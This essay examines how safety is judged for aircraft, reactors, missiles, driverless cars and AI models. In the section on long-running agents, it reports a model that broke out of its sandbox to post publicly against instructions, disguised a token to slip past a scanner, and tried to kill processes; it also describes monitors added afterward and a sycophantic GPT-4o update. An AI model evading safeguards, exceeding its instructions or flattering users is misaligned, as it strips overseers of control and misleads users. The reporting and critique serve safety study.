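Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, lacked many of the features that had made the records of earlier airliners useful. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, an unusual cruising altitude and a nose that tilted down so the pilots could see the runway. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000.

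Concorde's one crash in 27 years was a high rate for the little flying it did. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and Downer puts their total at about 50,000 flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a recent worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. An aircraft that matched this average would have had only about a 2% chance of a fatal crash in 50,000 flights.

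The comparison is somewhat unfair to Concorde, because airliners of all kinds crashed more often in its day. One crash also gives only an imprecise estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval from about one crash in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. Concorde was probably much less safe than its contemporaries, as Downer says, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The opposite claim would have been weaker still. If Concorde had retired after 50,000 flights without a crash, the rule of three would have supported only a claim that its crash rate was no higher than about one in 17,000 flights.

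Operators of a small fleet can still get useful warnings by studying events that are more common than crashes. In the Paris accident, a strip of metal on the runway cut one of Concorde's tyres, and a piece of the tyre struck the wing, leading to a fuel leak and fire. Concorde's tyres had burst dozens of times before, and in several cases debris had pierced a fuel tank. Operators could have learned much about the danger from these incidents, even though the crash record was too short to reveal it.

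Nuclear reactors have the same shortage of operating experience. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, about 400 were operating worldwide. Downer calculates that even if all 400 or so had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that American regulators require. Reactors also differ from one another far more than airliners do. Some cool their fuel with pressurised water and others with boiling water or gas, each type has had several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks.

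The operating record of nuclear reactors is short, but it can still reveal a high failure rate. Downer cites historical estimates of roughly one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, depending partly on whether Fukushima counts as one meltdown or three. Official assessments had predicted a far lower rate.

After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts in other countries said that those reactors were too unlike their own for the accidents to matter. Downer rightly answers that if another design's accidents are irrelevant, its years without accidents must be irrelevant too. But an accident can be relevant to one plant and irrelevant to another. At Chernobyl, the reactor's power tended to rise when its cooling water boiled, and most Western reactors are designed so that it falls. At Fukushima, the sea flooded backup generators, which could happen at any plant that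 keeps its generators low and near the water, whatever its reactor type. Comparing mechanisms in this way, as Steel recommends for animal studies, is better than accepting or rejecting another design's whole record.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A long record with earlier models is not enough to show that a new aircraft is safe if it differs from them in a way that affects safety. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as a modified version of an aircraft it first certified in 1967. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

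Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. In some manoeuvres this made the nose tend to rise, and the pilot's control column did not resist as smoothly as the rules required. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the aim was to make the MAX handle like its predecessor. MCAS made the two aircraft more alike in ordinary flight, but it also introduced a new way for the MAX to fail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In both MAX crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

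The FAA's approval depended on several judgements of likeness. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined most of them:

| Judgement | What supported it | The difference that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The MAX is a modified 737 | A shared basic design and long service by earlier models | The new engines altered its handling |
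| MCAS is an extension of the existing speed trim system | It is technically part of that system | It moved the stabiliser to change how the column felt, which the regulations had never considered |
| MCAS is like the version on an earlier Boeing tanker | Boeing reused the data, architecture and assumptions | Its function and implementation differed in important ways |
| Airline pilots will respond to a fault as quickly as test pilots | Long-standing FAA guidance | Test pilots know which fault is coming |

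Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to assess only the parts of an aircraft that it changes and any parts that the changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that the rule works well for separate changes. It also found that the rule does not adequately address how changes accumulate, or how they interact with one another and with the crew. During development, Boeing also extended MCAS from tight turns at high speed to low speeds, where it acted more aggressively, without updating all of the safety documents.

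The assumption about pilots shows how much can depend on one number. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to notice a fault and three more to respond. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. After ten seconds the figure is 2.7 degrees, and Boeing's own hazard assessment had found that the failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took longer than that. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found substantially slower responses, even to events that the pilots were expecting.

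Boeing had a reason to describe MCAS as familiar. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting where employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had expressly called it new. Both accounts can be true, because a company can mention that something is new without drawing attention to it. The international reviewers thought the FAA had not understood MCAS's importance because information about it had arrived in fragments, delivered to groups that did not talk to one another.

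Barnes's theory of classification partly fits this case, because past usage did not settle whether MCAS was "new" or "an extension", and Boeing's interests favoured one answer. Downer makes a similar point about regulation in general, since regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for "light modifications" but can never perfectly define what counts as light. However, the label did not change how far MCAS could move the stabiliser or how many sensors it used, so engineers could have found the danger under either description. Downer accordingly attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and distinguishes them from epistemic accidents, which even careful engineers can expect.

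The period between the two 737 MAX crashes also tested how well evaluation in use works. From the first crash, the FAA recognised that the MAX did not share its predecessors' safety record, and it estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, because it judged that warned pilots would cope until then. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

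### What counted as success for Patriot

Investigators agree on how many 737 MAX aircraft crashed. With Patriot, people disagreed for years about how often the system had worked. Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, report that crews fired 159 Patriots at 47 Scuds during the Gulf War. They then trace the claimed success rate as American government agencies examined the evidence more closely:

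- about 100% in the first reports during the war
- 42 Scuds out of 45
- 90% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then 80% and 50%
- 60% overall
- 25% "with confidence", then 9% "with complete confidence"
- by April 1992, one Scud destroyed in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel

Collins and Pinch warn that Patriot may have destroyed more Scuds than the one or two given in later estimates. Those estimates count only the Scuds that people can be sure it destroyed, so a demand for stronger proof will lower the figure even if no new evidence appears.

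"Success" also had several meanings. President George H. W. Bush said during the war that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later explained to Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. A Patriot might also knock a Scud off course or break its body without destroying the warhead, which could count as a success but protected a city less than destroying the warhead would. Even when a warhead hit nothing, Patriot may not have been the reason, since Scuds were inaccurate and many would have landed harmlessly anyway.

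Patriot could also have succeeded politically without hitting anything. The United States needed to keep Israel out of the war so that Arab countries would stay in the coalition, and Israel did stay out. If Patriot reassured Israelis that someone was defending them, it served that aim. Collins and Pinch use the term "evidential context" for the question that people take a result to answer, and point out that the same result can be good or bad depending on that context.

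Raytheon, which made Patriot, continued to claim that the system had shot down most of the Scuds. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that it had failed almost completely. A shared definition of success would not have ended their dispute, because they also disagreed about what had happened in the sky, but without one nobody could have said what evidence would end it. Anyone monitoring a system in use should therefore decide what counts as success before the results arrive, and record enough detail for others to apply a different definition later.

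### Self-driving cars and human drivers

Different reporting practices can distort comparisons between the crash rates of self-driving and conventional cars. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* analysed crashes that companies reported to the state between September 2014 and March 2017. The self-driving cars' reported crash rate was about twelve times that of conventional cars, with one crash every 42,017 miles against one about every 500,000. California required the companies to report even minor damage, and in 60% of the crashes the vehicles' relative speed was below 10 miles per hour. Ordinary drivers often don't report such minor crashes, so much of the gap could have come from differences in reporting.

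In the most common crash, a conventional car ran into the back of a self-driving one. This happened twice as often as comparable collisions between conventional cars. A self-driving car that brakes unexpectedly can cause more of these crashes without being at fault in any of them, since a court might blame the driver behind. Whether the roads will become safer depends more on the total number of crashes than on who is at fault.

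Early records also mixed different systems. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* gives figures for Waymo's self-driving cars, which drove 6.1 million miles with a trained safety driver on board in 2019 and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. About 99% of the miles were therefore driven with a safety driver, whom passengers in the driverless service would not have. Waymo tried to correct for this by simulating what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, and 29 of the 47 "contact events" in the record were simulated collisions. The correction is sensible, but it makes the record depend on how well the simulation predicted other people's reactions.

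By 2025, Waymo's cars had driven enough miles without a driver to compare their crash rates directly with those of human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark and 85% fewer with serious injuries. The second figure is less certain because it is based on only a few crashes.

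The human benchmark came from police reports of crashes in the same areas. Kusano and colleagues restricted it to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that the Waymo cars used, and adjusted it for where in each city the cars drove. They also raised the human rate because, by an official estimate, about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This correction favours Waymo, but without it a reduction of 80% would still be about 70%.

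The matching is much better than in the early Californian comparison, but incomplete. The benchmark represents an average driver in an average car, so it includes drunk drivers and cars with old brakes. It is a fair standard for deciding whether replacing typical drivers would reduce injuries, but beating it doesn't show that the driverless cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The record is also too short to establish much about deaths, since 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock said were needed.

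When a fleet expands to a new city, its past record becomes a weaker guide to its current use, and an overall average can hide a problem there. Suppose that a fleet has driven 50 million miles with one injury crash per million, and then has four injury crashes in its first million miles in a snowy city. The combined rate is 54 crashes in 51 million miles, or 1.06 per million. That is a rise of only 6%, although the rate in the new city is four times as high as before. Separate rates for each city would show the difference, but only after enough driving in the new one.

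Software updates raise a similar question about which version of a system a record describes. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo changed the software to prevent this, but the school district reported further cases, and in December the company recalled the software to correct it. Nobody was hurt, and a record of crashes would not include these events. A developer that updates its cars every few weeks can rerun old situations in simulation to look for new mistakes, but on Strigini's strict view each update starts a new record.

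### A chatbot that passed its tests

AI companies can update a model for hundreds of millions of people at once, so a mistake can spread faster than it could through any car fleet. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

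OpenAI said on 2 May that the update had done well in its standard tests. The company had also given the new version to a small number of ordinary users and compared their reactions with those of people who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

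The trial with users largely avoided the usual problem of unrealistic conditions, because real people were using the product for their own purposes. The fault lay in what OpenAI measured. People often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures whether they like the replies may favour a flattering model. More users would have made the result more precise without making it a better guide to whether the model was good for them. As with Patriot, the result depended on how success was defined. OpenAI later said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures looked good.

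### Agents that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for long periods. The company ran its usual tests, then let some employees use the model under monitoring. During that use, the model failed in ways that the tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the model from reaching outside systems, blocked it, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox. Earlier models had given up at this point.

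In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. It stated openly that it did this to get round the scanner.

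Both cases involve persistence. A short test shows most of what a model will do at an obstacle if the model stops at the first one, but the test ends before the relevant behaviour begins if the model keeps trying for hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of finding a way out on each attempt. Facing the same obstacle, it will succeed about 5% of the time in a test of five attempts and about 87% of the time in a session of 200.

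OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It checked the changes by recreating a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

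Aviation uses the same kind of recursive practice, but there is still little evidence that it has succeeded here. The replays covered situations that OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in them. The weeks without a serious incident are hard to interpret without the number of sessions. The monitor may also have missed serious incidents, since an earlier version of the model had worked out what a scanner could not detect.

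The label "low severity" is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the result was minor, but the attempt was more serious. Aviation investigators study near misses because luck may not prevent the next accident.

### What a staged release can reveal

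After this experience, OpenAI recommended starting with limited, monitored use and expanding access gradually, on the grounds that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Such a staged release exposes a system to real conditions while few people depend on it. How much it reveals depends on the number of uses, the failure rate, and how often somebody notices a failure. The expected number of failures noticed is

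uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed

Suppose that a company allows 10,000 sessions in the first stage and its staff notice one failure in five. If the product later reaches 100 million sessions, the figures are:

| Failure rate | Chance of noticing at least one in the first stage | Failures in 100 million later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 10,000 |
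| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | 100 |

A staged release therefore finds common failures well but is poor at finding rare ones, even if the early users are typical. Better monitoring helps as much as more sessions do. If the staff noticed every failure, the chance of catching the one-in-10,000 problem would rise from 18% to 63%.

Early users are often atypical. Employees of an AI company know what a model can do and rarely try to commit fraud with it. A random sample of customers would be more representative, but it would still miss conditions that arise only later or on a larger scale. Criminals may ignore a product until enough people use it to make an attack worthwhile, and people may habitually rely on bad advice for months before it does harm. If a company expands access in steps, each step tests again whether the earlier users resembled the later ones.

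Staging also limits damage only if the company can undo what happens. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen its method, and six later record-breaking entries cited the submission.

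## Evaluation after a failure

A failure leaves evidence of its cause even when the damage cannot be undone. Investigators collect wreckage and records, propose an explanation, recreate the conditions they think were present, and see whether the failure happens again. Unlike testers before release, who choose the conditions and observe the result, investigators know the result and have to work out the conditions.

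Reproducing a failure shows that a cause could have produced it, which is weaker than showing that it did. Suppose a customer returns a wet garden lamp, and the engineer suspects either a cracked seal or a loose screw. She cracks the seal of a new lamp, sprays it and finds water inside. That doesn't help her choose, because a loose screw would let in water too. The general rule is

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A ÷ chance of the evidence if B)

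If each fault would let water into the lamp 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and finding the lamp wet doesn't change the odds. If she also finds rust around the screw, which occurs in 80% of lamps with loose screws and 10% of those with cracked seals, the odds in favour of the loose screw rise eightfold. Investigators therefore look for evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than the others. They also have to judge whether a reconstruction is similar enough to the event, and hers may not be, because her test lamp is new and the one that failed had spent two winters outdoors.

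### The joint that failed on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to a joint in the right booster rocket. Crews assembled each booster from large steel segments and sealed the gap at every joint with two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick. When the rocket ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap. The same pressure widened the gap over about the first 0.6 seconds, so the ring had to move quickly, but cold rubber is slow to regain its shape. A compressed O-ring at 75°F (24°C) responded five times as fast as one at 30°F (−1°C).

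Film showed smoke coming from the joint less than a second after ignition, and a flame at the same place 58 seconds into the flight. Salvage teams later recovered pieces from both sides of a hole burned there. The Commission rejected several rival explanations because they would have left different traces. For example, a hole wider than an inch in the steel wall would have burst the whole case within milliseconds. A crack in the propellant would have kept the pressure high for about a minute, but the radio data ruled that out.

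Engineers then built small rigs that imitated the widening gap and the rising pressure. When the gap started at 0.020 inches, the rings usually sealed even at 25°F. When it started at 0.004 inches, the average for the failed joint, they did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently only at 55°F. The tighter fit was worse because the squeezed ring filled its groove, so gas had no space to get behind it and push.

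Cold rubber was one of several things that could make the rings fail. Putty inside the joint could hold back the gas. It did so for 0.53 seconds in one test at 75°F and for 1.9 seconds in another at 20°F, by which time the gap would have been fully open. Rain had probably entered the joints too, and in some tests ice stopped the second ring from sealing. The Commission did not single out the cold. It blamed a design that was too sensitive to many factors, including temperature, dimensions and reuse.

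The rigs also differed from the rocket in keeping the gap equal all the way round, whereas real segments were slightly out of round and bent at launch. The Commission admitted that the small-scale tests "do not faithfully reproduce what happens in the real joint". Its identification of the joint as the source of the leak is still secure, because it also rests on the film and the wreckage. What happened inside the joint is less certain. The leak may have continued unseen between the smoke and the flame, or debris may have plugged it until the rocket's movements opened it again.

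### The earlier flights and the forecast

Ships retrieved the boosters from the sea after each launch, so engineers could inspect the O-rings. The shuttle had flown 24 times before, and the boosters sank on one of those flights. Simonoff (1999) lists the temperature and the number of damaged rings for the other 23:

| Temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|
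| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 66 to 69°F | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 to 75°F | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 76 to 81°F | 5 | 0 | 0 |

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned time, 27 degrees below the coldest temperature in this record. The air had warmed to 36°F when Challenger took off, but the coldest part of the failed joint was about 28°F.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, raised the alarm that afternoon. Their seal expert, Roger Boisjoly, described that evening's telephone conference with NASA in testimony to the Presidential Commission. Thiokol advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. On the earlier flight at that temperature, gas had blown past a ring and left soot "just like coal" over nearly a third of the joint's circumference. When someone objected that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F, Boisjoly replied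 that the damage on the colder flight was much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he could not.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected Thiokol's reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the advice, though he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then talked privately with their engineers for about half an hour, overruled them and recommended the launch.

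*O-rings and production pressure*, an essay on a memoir by Thiokol's Allan McDonald, recounts another objection, from the NASA manager Stanley Reinartz. He said he understood that the motors were qualified from 40 to 90°F, which didn't fit with a limit of 53°F or with launching at 26°F. He may have been thinking of the propellant, a huge mass that cools slowly. The Commission put its temperature at 57°F on launch day, above the specified minimum of 40°F, while the O-rings were near or below freezing. The motor could therefore be inside or outside its approved range, depending on which part's temperature people meant.

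Boisjoly said that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that flying was safe, but that night its engineers felt they had to show that it was unsafe. Robert Lund, the vice president who changed his recommendation, testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, noticed that nobody could have proved it. Five of the six joints held, so cold did not always make the seals fail.

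### The missing flights

The Presidential Commission found that managers that evening looked for a pattern only among the seven flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious trend. The 16 flights without O-ring damage had all launched at 66°F or above.

Including them changes the picture. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones that engineers could inspect. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights would happen to include the four coldest would be

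(ways to choose the other 3 from 19) ÷ (ways to choose 7 from 23) = 969 ÷ 245,157 ≈ 0.4%

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line at 65°F was chosen after seeing the results. But plotting all the flights on one graph would have been enough to raise the question.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis. They used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the probability of an event. Applied to Simonoff's figures, the method gives

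log-odds that a particular O-ring is damaged = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F

The fitted curve gives a 26% probability of O-ring damage at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the temperature that Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used for the Challenger launch. The 31°F estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 99%, because no earlier flight had been colder than 53°F. Reweighting those flights could not help for the same reason. The estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest of them.

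Ring damage also did not always lead to disaster, since every earlier flight with damage had returned safely. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a warmer day would have made the launch much safer, but a 2% risk would still mean losing one shuttle in every 50 flights on average.

Comparing flights is also complicated by a change in how the joints were checked before launch. Engineers pumped gas between the two rings in each joint to test the seals, and over the years they raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that later let hot gas reach the first ring. In the joints at the rocket's nozzle, damage appeared on 12% of flights checked at the lowest pressure and 88% of those checked at the highest, so the check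 itself was making damage more likely. Flight records alone cannot fully separate the effects of pressure and cold, but laboratory tests of the rubber can help because they did not involve the putty. Thiokol had told NASA in August 1985 that cold slowed the rings.

### What people could have known

The Commission thought the managers should have seen the danger. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall center, which was responsible for the boosters, summarises the Commission's verdict as a finding that the managers failed to prevent a "predictable accident".

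The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in 1996. She argued that over several years engineers had come to accept damage they had first regarded as a warning, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the idea that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. The original designers expected no erosion of the O-rings. When erosion appeared, engineers measured how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal. Mulloy told the Commission that rings had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, while the worst loss in one of these joints was 0.053 inches. This suggested a safety factor of more than two for erosion, but it did not show how a cold ring would move.

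*O-rings and production pressure* disagrees with her about what the evidence implies. It says that the engineers had specific, well-supported worries for at least a year and that managers put business interests first. The managers were under commercial pressure, because NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract, but that doesn't prove anyone consciously traded safety for money.

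Trevor Pinch thought researchers were too ready to assume that the technical facts had been clear, and Downer recounts that he urged them, in a 1991 paper on Challenger, to "bite the bullet of technical uncertainty". Downer suggests that Vaughan's own evidence supports a similar reading. Complex machines constantly depart from predictions in small ways, and on this reading engineers could not have known in advance which departures were dangerous.

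Hindsight makes this hard to judge, because after an accident people remember the warning that came true and forget the many that did not. It helps to ask whether the warning stood out at the time. Downer's reading is plausible for the first signs of erosion, when the O-rings were one oddity among many. It is much less plausible for the night before the launch, when engineers had identified a mechanism, named a temperature limit and opposed this particular flight. They could not have known that the joint would fail, and even the later analysis gives a minimum estimate for the probability of failure of only about one in eight. But they knew that the forecast temperature was far outside their experience and that the seals responded more slowly in the cold, which was enough to justify a delay.

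NASA's methods had made the danger harder to see. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything". The agency's records listed the O-ring problem as closed five days before the launch. Thiokol had requested the closure while still looking for a solution, and its employee Brian Russell said he made the request because he was asked to. Mulloy called the entry an error.

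### The Comet in a water tank

Investigators quickly identified the joint in the Challenger accident, but investigators had no such clue when a de Havilland Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba in January 1954. The airline grounded its Comet fleet, and engineers made dozens of changes to deal with possible causes, including fire. Flights resumed in March, but a second Comet broke up near Naples in April.

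De Havilland's pressure tests had made metal fatigue seem unlikely. A test section of the cabin had lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles, while the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. But the company had already used the same section in strength tests, at up to twice the normal pressure. This overload stretched parts of the metal, and when the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal squeezed those parts, which delayed the cracks.

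After the second crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough in England took a Comet that had already been in service and put its whole cabin in a tank of water. Engineers filled the cabin with water and repeatedly pumped in more to imitate the pressure of a flight, while jacks flexed the wings. Water hardly compresses, so a split would not cause an explosion that destroyed the evidence. The cabin failed after about 3,000 flights, some 1,200 of them real and the rest simulated. The failure began at the corner of an escape-hatch window.

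This cabin lasted more than twice as long as the first lost aircraft and more than three times as long as the second. Fatigue lives vary a great deal among nominally identical structures, and 3,000 flights was much closer to the real figures than 18,000, so the mismatch is less serious than it looks. The tank test alone could show only that a Comet might fail in this way. Salvage crews then recovered part of the Elba aircraft's roof, where fatigue had started at the corner of a different opening, and this connected the kind of failure found in the tank to the accident.

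### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Aircraft makers learned from the Comet, but metal fatigue surprised them again. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was at 24,000 feet over Hawaii when about 18 feet of its roof tore away. The accident killed a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, and injured 65 people, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Downer uses the accident as his main case of an epistemic accident.

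The designers had expected cracks and tried to limit the damage from them. They divided the aluminium skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect a spreading crack. A torn panel was supposed to flap open and release the air safely, and the design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. To test this, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, because its engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. The skin flapped open as planned. The company also put half a cabin through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the number it was designed for, and found no major cracks.

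The Aloha aircraft had made about 90,000 flights, far fewer than the test cabin's cycles. Downer, drawing on the NTSB's investigation, lists three differences that mattered: the aircraft was 19 years old, it flew in warm, salty air, and the glue between its overlapping sheets of metal had not bonded properly. Salt water seeped between the sheets and corroded them, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many rivet holes along one line, then suddenly joined into a crack too long for the straps to contain.

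Boeing's tests were consistent with one another partly because its engineers based them on the same assumption, that cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them before they became dangerous. They therefore tested single large cuts and a new, well-bonded cabin in dry air, and neither test could reveal a row of small cracks that joined up. The company later tested an older cabin, but it was properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii.

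Some doubt remains about how the roof came off. According to a later hypothesis, known as "fluid hammer", a small panel opened first, as the designers intended, and a sudden blockage of the hole then caused a surge of pressure. Downer thinks this complicates the story without changing his argument. But if the hypothesis is right, the fail-safe panels are less clearly to blame, so his example depends partly on which reconstruction is correct.

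### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow described the "normal accident", in which several minor faults combine in a way that nobody could have predicted. "Normal" here means inevitable, not common. Downer modelled the epistemic accident, which results from a false but well-grounded belief, on the normal accident.

Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. By his account, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled cooling water. Backup valves were closed, and a tag covered the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck while its indicator gave a false reading. Each fault was ordinary, but if a plant has a billion possible combinations of faults, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster during the plant's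 lifetime, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unlucky combination of minor faults | A false belief that had good support |
| Most likely in | Systems with many parts that affect one another quickly | New designs that go beyond past experience |
| Chance of an exact repeat | Very low | High until someone corrects the belief |
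| What engineers learn | Little about the individual parts | That one of their theories was wrong |

Fixing the valve that failed in a normal accident does little to prevent the next disaster, which will involve other parts. But after an epistemic accident, every similar machine may have the same hidden weakness, as the second Comet did, so investigators have an urgent reason to inspect the rest of the fleet even before they understand every detail.

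Downer also argues that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best beliefs are uncertain. This does not strictly follow, since all the accidents so far could have resulted from carelessly formed beliefs, while the carefully formed beliefs happened to be true. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so his conclusion is very likely right, but his argument does not show how common such accidents are.

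### Fukushima and the charge of excusing negligence

The obvious objection is that this idea gives manufacturers an excuse after any disaster, since they can say that their false belief was reasonable at the time. Downer anticipates this and answers that many accidents, perhaps most, still involve blameworthy mistakes, though he offers no simple rule for identifying them. He points out that nobody punishes scientists when later research overturns their ideas about cancer. The comparison is imperfect, because passengers risk their lives on an engineer's belief and usually cannot examine the evidence for it.

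It is fairer to judge the people responsible by the evidence they had and the further checks they could reasonably have made. Even in the Aloha case, the result is mixed. Laboratory work and tests supported Boeing's original belief about cracks. But the industry had known for years that some early 737s had poor bonding that led to cracking, and the NTSB criticised the airline's maintenance. If Boeing knew about the poor bonding when it chose a well-bonded cabin for its later test, that choice is harder to defend than the original design.

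The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows how much the answer can depend on the date. A tsunami went over the plant's flood defences and disabled its cooling. Downer argues that this was at least partly an epistemic accident. The defences worked as designed, but their designers had relied on a mistaken estimate of the largest possible earthquake. That estimate reflected the best seismology of their time. Regulators used the same estimate in their models, so their assessment could not expose the error.

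The original design may have rested on a reasonable mistake, but seismologists learned more in the decades after the plant was built. Downer acknowledges in a footnote that the design arguably did not reflect the best science available by 2011, and that this weakens his case if operators have a duty to keep up. Operators surely have that duty when a mistake could force tens of thousands of people from their homes. In 2008 the plant's operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there might reach 15.7 metres, more than twice the height it had planned for. It commissioned further study but had not raised the defences when the tsunami struck in 2011.

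### The person with a bicycle

Self-driving cars record what their software does, so investigators can sometimes follow a failure in fractions of a second. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructs the sequence from the NTSB's findings and other published reports:

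| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 seconds | It classified her as "other", treated her as a stationary object and steered slightly |
| 1.2 seconds | It classified her as a bicycle and recognised an emergency, but a built-in delay of one second held back any action |
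| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alarm |

Each time the software changed her category, the part that predicted her path could no longer use her earlier positions. The software also assigned no goal to "other" objects or to pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing, so its predictions for them depended on those earlier positions.

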